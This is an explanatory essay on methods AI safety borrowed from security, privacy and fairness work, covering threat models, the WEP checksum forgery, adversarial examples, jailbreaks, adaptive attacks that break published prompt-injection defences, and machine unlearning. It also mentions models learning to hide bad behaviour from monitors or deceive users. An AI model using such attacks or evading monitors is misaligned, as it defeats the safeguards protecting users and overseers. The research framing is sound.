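# Borrowed Methods in AI Safety and the Threat Models They Inherit

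## What a threat model is and how a method depends on one

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through what people do with them or through what the systems do themselves. The field is young, and many of its methods predate it. Researchers took unlearning and differential privacy from work on data protection, concept erasure from work on fairness, red-teaming and anomaly detection from computer security, adversarial examples from the study of attacks on classifiers, and behavioural testing from software evaluation. The people who developed these methods had a particular kind of damage and a particular culprit in mind, and someone who applies a method to a new problem may never learn what those were.

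### Threat models and success criteria

A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, what they can see and change, what they want, and what the defender is protecting. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to test its vault. If the bank worries about burglars who sneak past the building's defences, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it worries about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files. If the testers fail to open the vault with lockpicks, that is some evidence that it is safe from burglars, but no evidence that it is safe from a smooth talker.

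Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. They treat the threat model as part of the defence because it makes claims about the defence falsifiable. If the inventor of a defence never says what it is meant to stop, there may be no experiment that could refute it, or refuting it is trivial because an attacker without limits can tamper with the model's weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves. They welcome attacks that exceed a defence's stated limits as useful research, but do not count them as breaking the defence.

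An attacker's knowledge usually depends on their access to the model. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add an intermediate gray-box category, in which an attacker might know a model's architecture but not its weights. They concede that white-box attacks assume a very well-informed attacker. Researchers study these attacks to find out how much harm is possible in the worst case.

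An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Security engineers have assumed such an attacker since the nineteenth century. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, they assume the enemy may know everything about how the system works except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against less informed attackers to be "of very limited utility".

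A success criterion is the test a defence must pass to count as working, and the main distinction is between average-case and worst-case criteria. Let F(x) be 1 if the defence fails on input x and 0 if it holds. The average-case score is the expected value of F(x) when x is drawn at random from some distribution. The worst-case score is the maximum of F(x) over every x that the threat model lets the attacker use, so a single bad input makes it 1. The two scores can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect, but the failure's rarity does not protect the system from an attacker who can search for it.

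Published attack success rates also depend on the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models. For example, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The rate at which a backdoor works and the rate at which a visual patch makes a robot fumble its task measure different risks, even if both are 40%.

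### Misuse and misalignment

Safety work deals with two sources of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as a hacker who gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, separates the two by who has the bad intent, because they need different countermeasures. In misuse "the user is an adversary", and in misalignment "the AI is an adversary". The paper's definition of misalignment is a bit narrower than the usual one because the system has to cause the harm knowingly, although "knowingly" here includes acting on a bias that it learned as a sort of instinct.

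A test for misuse gives little evidence about misalignment, and vice versa. CSET gives the example of a tool that plants hidden instructions to trick an office assistant into emailing out confidential data. Good results against that tool do not show whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own, without an attacker. Progress on one problem can also worsen the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a malicious user. They think alignment methods that don't raise this risk are possible in principle.

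*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. On this view, threat modelling is itself a borrowed method misapplied to AI harms, and the hazard analysis used in safety engineering suits them better. This objection seems right for the narrow security sense of threat modelling, which is concerned with protecting an information system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is weaker against the broader definition above, under which the defender can be protecting people outside the system and the system can be the source of harm.

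Khlaaf's more general complaint, which is harder to answer, is that AI researchers adopted techniques from safety and security without the working context that practitioners used to decide when to apply them. One example is failure modes and effects analysis, a hardware method that relies on measured rates of random part failure. Software mostly fails because of design flaws, which no one can find by measuring how often components wear out.

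### Five questions to ask of a borrowed method

1. Who or what is the adversary? It may be a person or a model. It may also be nobody, as with noise and accidents.
2. What can it see and change? The range runs from typing inputs into a chat window to planting training data or editing weights.
3. What unit does the method protect? It could be one person's record in a dataset, the label on an image, or a capability such as knowing how to make a weapon. A promise about one unit rarely converts into a promise about another. A developer can remove every trace of a record and leave the capability intact, because a thousand other records taught the same thing.
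4. What counts as success, and does the test look at the average or the worst case?
5. Does the protected system itself cooperate? A database does not behave differently because an auditor is looking at it. For a capable model that is an open question, and Shah and colleagues plan part of their defence as if the model were an untrusted insider, the employee with a badge and bad intentions.

### A checksum meets an attacker

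CRC-32 is a checksum, a short number that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The sender treats the message's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides that polynomial by a fixed one and keeps the 32-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ.

This works extremely well against noise. Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues (2002) give the odds in *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations*, a memo on choosing an error check for storage networks. If interference garbles one stretch of a message, flipping each bit in it with probability one half, a 32-bit CRC always detects the damage when the stretch is 32 bits or shorter. When the stretch is longer than 33 bits, the CRC misses the damage with probability 2⁻³², or about once in 4.3 billion. The memo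 also notes that the checksum c is linear, meaning c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y), where ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or, which flips a bit wherever the other string has a 1. A router that alters a packet's header can therefore patch the checksum without recomputing it from scratch.

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the security protocol of the early Wi-Fi standard, used CRC-32 to keep people from tampering with messages. The sender took a message M, appended c(M), and encrypted the pair by combining it with a keystream K, a long run of random-looking bits that a cipher generates from a secret key and a public number. What went out over the radio was

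C = K ⊕ ⟨M, c(M)⟩.

In 2001 Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed how to change such a message undetected. The attacker picks a pattern Δ with a 1 at every bit to flip, computes its checksum, and sends

C′ = C ⊕ ⟨Δ, c(Δ)⟩ = K ⊕ ⟨M ⊕ Δ, c(M) ⊕ c(Δ)⟩ = K ⊕ ⟨M ⊕ Δ, c(M ⊕ Δ)⟩.

The last step follows from linearity, the same property that is convenient for routers. The receiver decrypts C′, finds an altered message with a valid checksum, and accepts it. The checksum misses random damage only once in 4.3 billion times, but it never detects this kind of change. The attacker doesn't need the key or the full contents of M. *Message Modification*, a slide from the same researchers, suggests altering the dollar amount in a funds transfer.

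A nonlinear checksum would have fixed that flaw, but anyone could still have computed it if, like CRC-32, it involved no secret. An attacker who learned the full contents of one packet could combine them with the ciphertext to recover K, and then use K to send any message with a valid checksum, because WEP required receivers to accept the same public number again. Borisov and colleagues conclude that only a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key, would stop this. The weak integrity protection also compromised confidentiality. An attacker could rewrite a packet's destination address so that the Wi-Fi access point decrypted the packet and forwarded it in readable form to a machine the attacker controlled.

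| Question | CRC-32 on a noisy line | CRC-32 in WEP |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the adversary? | Nobody; random noise | A person with a radio |
| What can it see and change? | Flips bits blindly | Reads the ciphertext and chooses which bits to flip |
| What unit does the method protect? | One message | One message |
| What counts as success? | Very few misses on average | No chosen change gets through |
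| Does the protected system cooperate? | Yes | Yes, to the point of decrypting packets for the attacker |

AI researchers make the same distinction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond, does not accept evidence that a system withstands random corruption as evidence that it withstands an adaptive adversary. Researchers disagree, however, about whether a misaligned model should be classed with noise or with adversaries. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use the contrast between a CRC and a keyed code to divide the field by intent. They assign deliberate attacks to AI security and the equivalent of noise to AI safety, where they list misaligned objectives alongside software bugs. Shah and colleagues instead class misalignment with adversaries.

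Whether a failure is labelled an accident or an attack probably matters less than whether failures adapt to the safeguard. Static on a line doesn't get better at evading a checksum, but a model in training might get better at evading a monitor. Shah and colleagues caution that training against a monitor's verdicts could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. This requires optimisation pressure but no malice. Where it happens, a test designed for accidents will overstate the model's safety.

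### The portability trap and four verdicts

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this sort of mistake the portability trap: the failure to see that a technical solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They blame it partly on computer scientists learning to admire code abstract enough to run anywhere. Machine learning strengthens the habit by sorting problems according to task, so that one classification algorithm appears to serve equally for predicting reoffending, loan default and bad employees. The trap exists even within a single domain, since two courts can have different fairness concerns. Statistical methods for adapting a model to new data do not solve the problem, because they represent a new context only as a shift in the distribution of features and labels. Selbst and colleagues were writing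 about social settings, but a new attacker is similar because it too appears nowhere in the code.

Researchers still borrow methods, for good reasons. A borrowed method brings definitions that other people already understand, benchmarks for comparing results and sometimes proofs, all of which are scarce in a young field. Demand has also grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Borisov and colleagues, who found serious flaws in WEP, still advise protocol designers to reuse past designs whenever they can. They wished WEP's designers had studied IPsec, an existing protocol for securing internet traffic, whose published problems were much like those they found in WEP.

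So the thing to judge is each borrowed assumption, and there are four possible verdicts. CRC-32 happens to supply a case of each.

- The assumption held. Wi-Fi also ran a CRC at a lower layer, as *Message Authentication in WEP*, another of the researchers' slides, points out. Its job there was to detect random bit errors, which is what CRCs are for.
- It failed in the new setting. WEP's designers relied on a check for blind errors to stop chosen ones.
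- It had already failed in the old setting. Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, examined ordinary internet traffic and found that about 1 packet in 30,000 failed a second, separate checksum, even on links where the CRC should have let through only 1 error in 4 billion. The arithmetic was fine. Much of the damage came from sources that a check on the link does not cover.
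- Researchers restated it, and then it held. A keyed code starts from the assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key, and under that assumption it blocks the forgeries that defeated WEP.

When a borrowed method fails, it is easy to blame the move to a new field for a weakness the method already had, and the two problems need different repairs. Restating the threat model may fix a method that failed because the attacker changed, but if the method never worked as claimed in its original field, transferring it more carefully will only reproduce the weakness.

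## Adversarial examples: from small image changes to jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In a well-known demonstration, an image classifier identifies a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels the same picture guacamole with 99% confidence after a change too faint for people to notice. Carlini (2024), in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, showed both pictures to alignment researchers and conceded that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole, but thought the example mattered because chatbots have a similar weakness. A model may refuse a dangerous question when a user asks it plainly but answer when the user words it differently. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. Researchers at first studied jailbreaks with the methods they had developed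 for images.

### The classical setting

A computer stores an image x as a list of numbers, which give the brightness of each colour at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier f takes the list and returns a label. If y is the correct label, the attacker looks for a second list of numbers, δ, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

The limit ε is often 8/255. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every number in the image by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

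The attacker finds δ with the same mathematics that trained the classifier. In training, a developer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Adversarial training, the main defence, combines the two. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

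E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every δ within the limit,

where L is the size of the error and E is the average over training images. In practice this means training the model on the worst images that the developer's own attack can find.

Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. This measure takes the worst case over changes to each image, then averages over images. Finding the best δ exactly is generally intractable, so testers use the best one their attack finds. A weak attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier, which makes the published figure too high.

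Researchers use the limit ε as a proxy for whether a person would still give an image the same label. Nobody can ask people about every altered image, so researchers assume that the original label holds for everything within ε of the original image. This is only roughly right. Using a small study with human participants, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that about a tenth of the attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, no longer fit their original labels. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would therefore score only about 90%. The limit can also be too tight. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable to a viewer, but it changes many of the pixel values by far more than ε.

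### Who attacks like this?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers have to keep their changes small. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs the fight to stay watchable, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer has to deliver the advertisement but can write the rest of the message from scratch. A thief can show a stolen phone's face-recognition camera anything. The researchers looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and did not find a compelling one.

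Papers on defences often cited the danger that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Wind knocks signs over too, so the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also tested the strongest defence then known for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own ε limit. When they changed only the background and left the digit legible, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%.

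Their simplest attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they increase the number of errors on such images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 hardened models. The 98 hardened against changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 12 points below the best ordinary model. The gap was 7.6 points when they were compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

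A rough calculation shows when that price is worth paying. Suppose a fraction p of all inputs comes from attackers who respect the limit, and an ordinary model gets all of those wrong. A hardened model that loses g points on ordinary inputs and scores r under attack makes fewer errors overall only if

p > g / (g + r).

For the average CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, with g = 12 and r = 53, attackers would have to supply 18% of the inputs. Spam filters may well face hostile input that often, but spammers don't limit their changes to an ε. The calculation also weights every error equally, though one successful attack might do far more harm than one ordinary mistake.

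Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper, disagrees with part of it. He argues that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters for security, and that errors close to ordinary images can be very easy to find. Goodfellow had helped introduce the ε limit as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so.

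The ε limit on the size of image changes was already a poor description of real attackers before anyone studied jailbreaks, but it let researchers agree on whether an attack or a defense had succeeded.

### Nine thousand papers and a plateau

If a developer can train a model by following gradients, a tester can attack it the same way, so checking a defence ought to be close to automatic. Nobody can find all the bugs in an ordinary program this way. Carlini claimed to be able to tell within two days whether an image defence works, but warned alignment researchers that even with this advantage, research on adversarial examples had produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem.

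The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark, shows the slowdown at 8/255. A method published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44%. The best figure was 65.9% by October 2020, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7%, which was still the top score in April 2026. The newest entries date from 2024, so a loss of interest may explain some of the recent flatness. But Bartoldson and colleagues did not expect more computing power to solve the problem. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

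Carlini also broke a defence in front of the audience. It had appeared that year at a top computer security conference, and its authors had supplied the code. The classifier scored 92% on unaltered images and close to 100% under the authors' own attack, which was suspicious because an attack should not make a model more accurate. Carlini changed one character of the evaluation code so that the attack searched in the opposite direction, and accuracy under attack fell to about 5%.

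This was apparently SABRE, a defence that Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke in four successive versions, each time by changing a single line of code. The original SABRE paper reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In correspondence, the SABRE team told Carlini that they meant it to withstand only the attacks in their paper, not future ones. Readers of a security paper would assume a much stricter criterion for success, but the reviewers accepted this one.

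Carlini called the demonstration an anecdote with a sample of one, and it would be unfair to judge the field by it. The leaderboard is better evidence because it records the field's best work.

### What changes with language models

In *Position*, whose subtitle includes the words "Not Making Any Progress", Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

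The correct label for an image depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right, so researchers had to limit how much the attacker could change the image. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so there is no natural place to set a limit, and attackers can write anything they like. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it, they can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Allowing this against an image classifier would make the contest pointless, because the attacker could simply train the classifier to be bad. It is still a meaningful attack on a chatbot, because someone who wants dangerous instructions does not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

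Jailbreaks also have no fixed correct label. Carlini asked the audience for a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. No one has such a function, so researchers optimise crude substitutes, and a model that withstands attacks based on one substitute may still fail in some other way.

Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different in the same way, so gradients are a poor guide and automated search is slow. Programs that needed little compute found better attacks on image classifiers than any person could, but the best attacks on language models often come from people. This makes attacks harder for some attackers, but it also means that a developer can't test a defence just by running the strongest known attack overnight.

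Finally, someone has to decide whether an output is harmful, and that someone is usually another language model. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share s of requests, and the grader misses a share m of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share k of the harmless ones. The published success rate will be

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)k.

Rando and colleagues note that many graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, which makes k large. Missing harmful answers is a worse error for safety. If a defence filters outputs with a model that resembles the grader, it will block the outputs the grader would have flagged, so the measured success rate drops to nearly zero however much harmful material gets past both. Human graders can be wrong too, since someone without expertise cannot tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. A model that refuses every request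 gets a perfect safety score, so testers also have to measure whether it is still useful, and there is no agreed test of that for a general-purpose model.

### Does a worst-case attacker bound accidents?

Many alignment researchers worry less about malicious users than about models that go wrong by themselves. Carlini argued that they should study attackers anyway, because a failure that someone can't cause on purpose won't happen by chance. Carlini and colleagues had earlier listed worst-case testing as one of three reasons to study adversarial examples, along with security and measuring progress towards human abilities.

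The argument is valid if the attacker can choose any input the system will meet in use. Again let F(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let A be the set of inputs the attacker can choose, and D the distribution of inputs the system meets in use. If F(x) = 0 for every x in A, and D only produces inputs in A, the system never fails in use. If instead a share q of the inputs from D lies outside A, we can conclude only that the failure rate is at most q.

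Even inside A, the bound can be loose when a defence is imperfect. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies 26.3% of images under attack, so its error rate under random noise within the same limit is at most 26.3%. Its error rate without noise is 6.3%.

If an attacker fails to fool a model within A, we learn nothing about how the model behaves outside A. For example, an image of a fallen stop sign differs from an image of a standing one by more than 8/255. Bunzel's figures suggest that hardening a model against small changes can make accidents more common, since most of the images a deployed classifier receives are unaltered.

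With language models, the condition is easier to meet for accidents that a single strange prompt sets off, because an attacker who can type anything can type whatever an innocent user might. But the accident Carlini mentioned was a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user, and it might discover that during training. A tester at a chat window has no access to the training process, so the tester's failure to make the model deceive anyone is weak evidence of what more training would do.

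FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, described a case like this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment proposals use a helper model to train or check the main one, for example by scoring its answers. If the helper has exploitable errors, training will tend to produce a main model that exploits them, just as it might teach a model to evade a monitor. To bound that risk, a tester would need at least as much control over the helper's inputs, and as much feedback from it, as the training process has.

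The tester must also look for the right harm, since a test for misuse reveals little about misalignment. The argument is also about attackers who *cannot* succeed, but a test shows only that particular attackers did not. SABRE attacked its own defence and failed to break it.

Carlini's argument is therefore a good reason to test with determined attackers, as long as they can try every route by which the accident could happen. Attackers who can only write prompts can do this for some accidents, but not for the ones that alignment researchers tend to fear most.

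### Reasons to expect an easier problem

After the talk, Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, and Carlini agreed that it might. An image can have a million continuous dimensions, while a text might have a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand.

This comparison depends on the size of the image, though. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, and an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can give each of them at most 17 values, so there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible pictures. A thousand words from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand make 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. By that count, a defender has more possible inputs to cover with text than in the small problem on which image researchers got stuck. Carlini's own reservation was that the problem may be easier, but nobody knows how to check a solution.

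Rando and colleagues discuss a better reason to hope that chatbots will be easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier has to keep labeling guacamole as guacamole while never giving a cat that label. A chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, which sounds easier. They respond that harmful knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. A filter that judges each answer separately would not catch such a request.

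A model can be highly capable without being robust, though some have hoped that robustness would come with capability. FAR.AI's researchers showed this with KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. KataGo was vulnerable even though Go programs train against opponents that are trying to beat them. In an early comparison of language models, Song's *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions but could be more vulnerable under attack, possibly because it was better at following instructions. FAR.AI's subjective estimates are a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it will be solved only afterwards, and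 a 35% chance that it will never be solved. The group set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that attackers be unable to cause catastrophes, even if they could still cause errors.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. The original papers had mostly tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power, and also held a competition with more than 500 human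 participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised on known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist example jailbreaks | 100% |
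| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist example prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, failed in every case tried. Success rates had been far lower for fixed attacks, as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% in the MetaSecAlign paper. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each one with a setup similar to that in its original paper.

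MELON is relevant to Kerckhoffs' principle because the defence relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden prompt. An attack with no knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time. Keeping the design secret lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points.

On a subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This shows that a developer who runs only automated attacks will miss some weaknesses. It doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, because it compares a crowd's combined efforts with a single program. Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, because attacks can fool automatic graders too.

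These defences failed because researchers who borrowed adversarial training for language models often left out the attacker that adapts to the model as it learns. Work on images had already shown that training against such an attacker gives real protection, at least against attacks of the same sort, while training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Researchers have since exposed the weak defences by testing them against adaptive attackers, but this has not yet produced a strong defence.

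### Do optimised attacks resemble real misuse?

*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, objects to how much of the literature is about optimised attacks. People can write jailbreaks by hand far more easily than they can design adversarial images, and few researchers have asked whether the jailbreaks that programs find matter for real safety problems. Researchers have also mostly ignored attackers who work through a long conversation, although such attackers are very common.

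The abstract also gives reasons to doubt the success rates. Newer models lecture users less and refuse less often, and many safety benchmarks do not match companies' current policies. A benchmark may therefore count an answer as a successful attack when the company would consider it acceptable.

Carlini is closer to this view than one might expect. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, a February 2024 lecture, Carlini said that a decade of research on attacks and defences had made little practical difference. The largest models used neither adversarial training nor randomised smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, against adversarial examples.

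Nasr and colleagues answer part of the objection, since human participants using ordinary language also broke the defences they attacked. But the study deliberately tested only whether a well-equipped attacker could break each defence, not how hard it was, so its success rates are poor estimates of how much misuse will happen. Realistic conversations are probably the better test for harms that become serious only when many people cause them, such as harassment. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, one patient attacker is enough, so a developer needs to know the worst case. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether a paper addresses a real security problem or aims to understand models better, and that readers judge it accordingly.

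### Deployed safeguards in late 2026

Rando and colleagues (ICML 2026) say that worst-case robustness has barely improved and that most models can still produce harmful output under attack. Developers often point out that each new model is harder to attack than the last. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but attribute it to progress on average-case weaknesses.

Companies have responded by adding safeguards around their models, such as separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Rando and colleagues accept that these clearly protect users. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though Google's Model Armor, the only proprietary product they tested, failed against more than 90% of their adaptive attacks.

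Outsiders have trouble measuring how well the layered systems work. Companies update them without notice, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different things. Companies also keep the design secret, which rules out the kind of adaptive test that exposed flaws in the published defences. A safeguard that a skilled team can break in a week may still stop nearly everyone who would misuse a model. To know how much protection it gives, developers and regulators would need to know how much time, skill and money a successful attack takes, which attack success rates don't measure.

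## Unlearning: from deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing something from a model after training. It began with privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have a company delete their personal data. This right to erasure is often called the right to be forgotten. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but if it has already trained a model on that row, the row has slightly changed a huge number of weights, and nobody can isolate its contribution and subtract it.

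*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often read Article 17 of the GDPR as covering trained models as well as stored data, though this is still debated. Requiring a developer to delete a whole model because one person objected would be an extreme reading, since the model also learned from thousands of other people. The obvious alternative is to retrain from scratch without that person's data, but for a large model this is often prohibitively expensive and would have to be repeated for the next request. Research on unlearning began as a search for a cheaper way to get the same result.

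### The retrained model as the standard

Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, and S the forget set, meaning the examples whose effect the developer wants to remove. A(D) is the original model, and A(D∖S) is the model that the same procedure produces without S. An unlearning method U is meant to change the original model into something close to the retrained one. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, A(D∖S) is a probability distribution over possible models, and the models that U produces should have nearly the same distribution.

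Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ.

The definition means that no outcome can be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. If ε and δ are both zero, every outcome is equally likely under both. The definition is modeled on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result.

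Suppose an auditor inspects a model's weights to decide whether the model ever learned from S, and let R be the set of models the auditor would flag. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of the models that never saw S, then the auditor will flag at most 5.5% of the unlearned ones. This limit applies to any auditor, so none can do much better than guessing.

This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the influence of particular records on the model. It does not require the model to do badly on S. If a retrained model would answer a question about S correctly, the unlearned model should too.

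### Retraining one shard at a time

The best-known shortcut, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), keeps the exact guarantee. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) introduced it. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains one model on each, passing no information between them. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. To answer a question, the developer runs it through all the models and combines their outputs.

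When someone requests deletion, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold the record and retrains from the copy saved before that slice. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) adds that a developer who can predict which groups are more likely to request deletion can reduce the amount of retraining further.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. The saving shrinks as more people request deletion at once. If 60 people do, and their records are scattered at random across the shards, the expected number of untouched shards is 20 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about one, so the developer has to retrain nearly everything.

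In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) likes SISA because the way the algorithm works proves the deletion. Nobody has to test whether a record still influences the other models, because they were never trained on it. However, large models tend to improve when a single model learns from more data, which is a reason not to divide the data among several. A developer also can't apply SISA to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

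Most methods for large models therefore adjust the existing weights in an attempt to approximate the retrained model. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. In a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, contestants tried to make a small face-image model match secretly retrained ones. By Liu's account, truly retrained models scored about 0.19 on the organisers' measure, the winning entry about 0.12 and plain gradient ascent about 0.06. Deletion is also hard to prove, because two different datasets can produce the same model, just as removing one of several points on a straight line leaves the fitted line unchanged. An outsider who sees only the weights may therefore be unable to verify that a company deleted anything.

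Unlearning thus had a weakness as a way to handle deletion requests before anyone applied it to knowledge about weapons. The definition was sound, but no method that suited large models was guaranteed to meet it.

### Fifty documents out of a thousand

Suppose a model's training data includes 1,000 documents about a dangerous topic, and a developer has found 50 of them and put them in the forget set. The original model answers 80% of test questions on the topic, and a model retrained on everything else, including the other 950 documents, answers 79%. Under the definition, a perfectly unlearned model would also answer 79%. If the developer wanted to remove the model's knowledge of the topic, this result is a failure, and a better unlearning method wouldn't help because the result already meets the definition.

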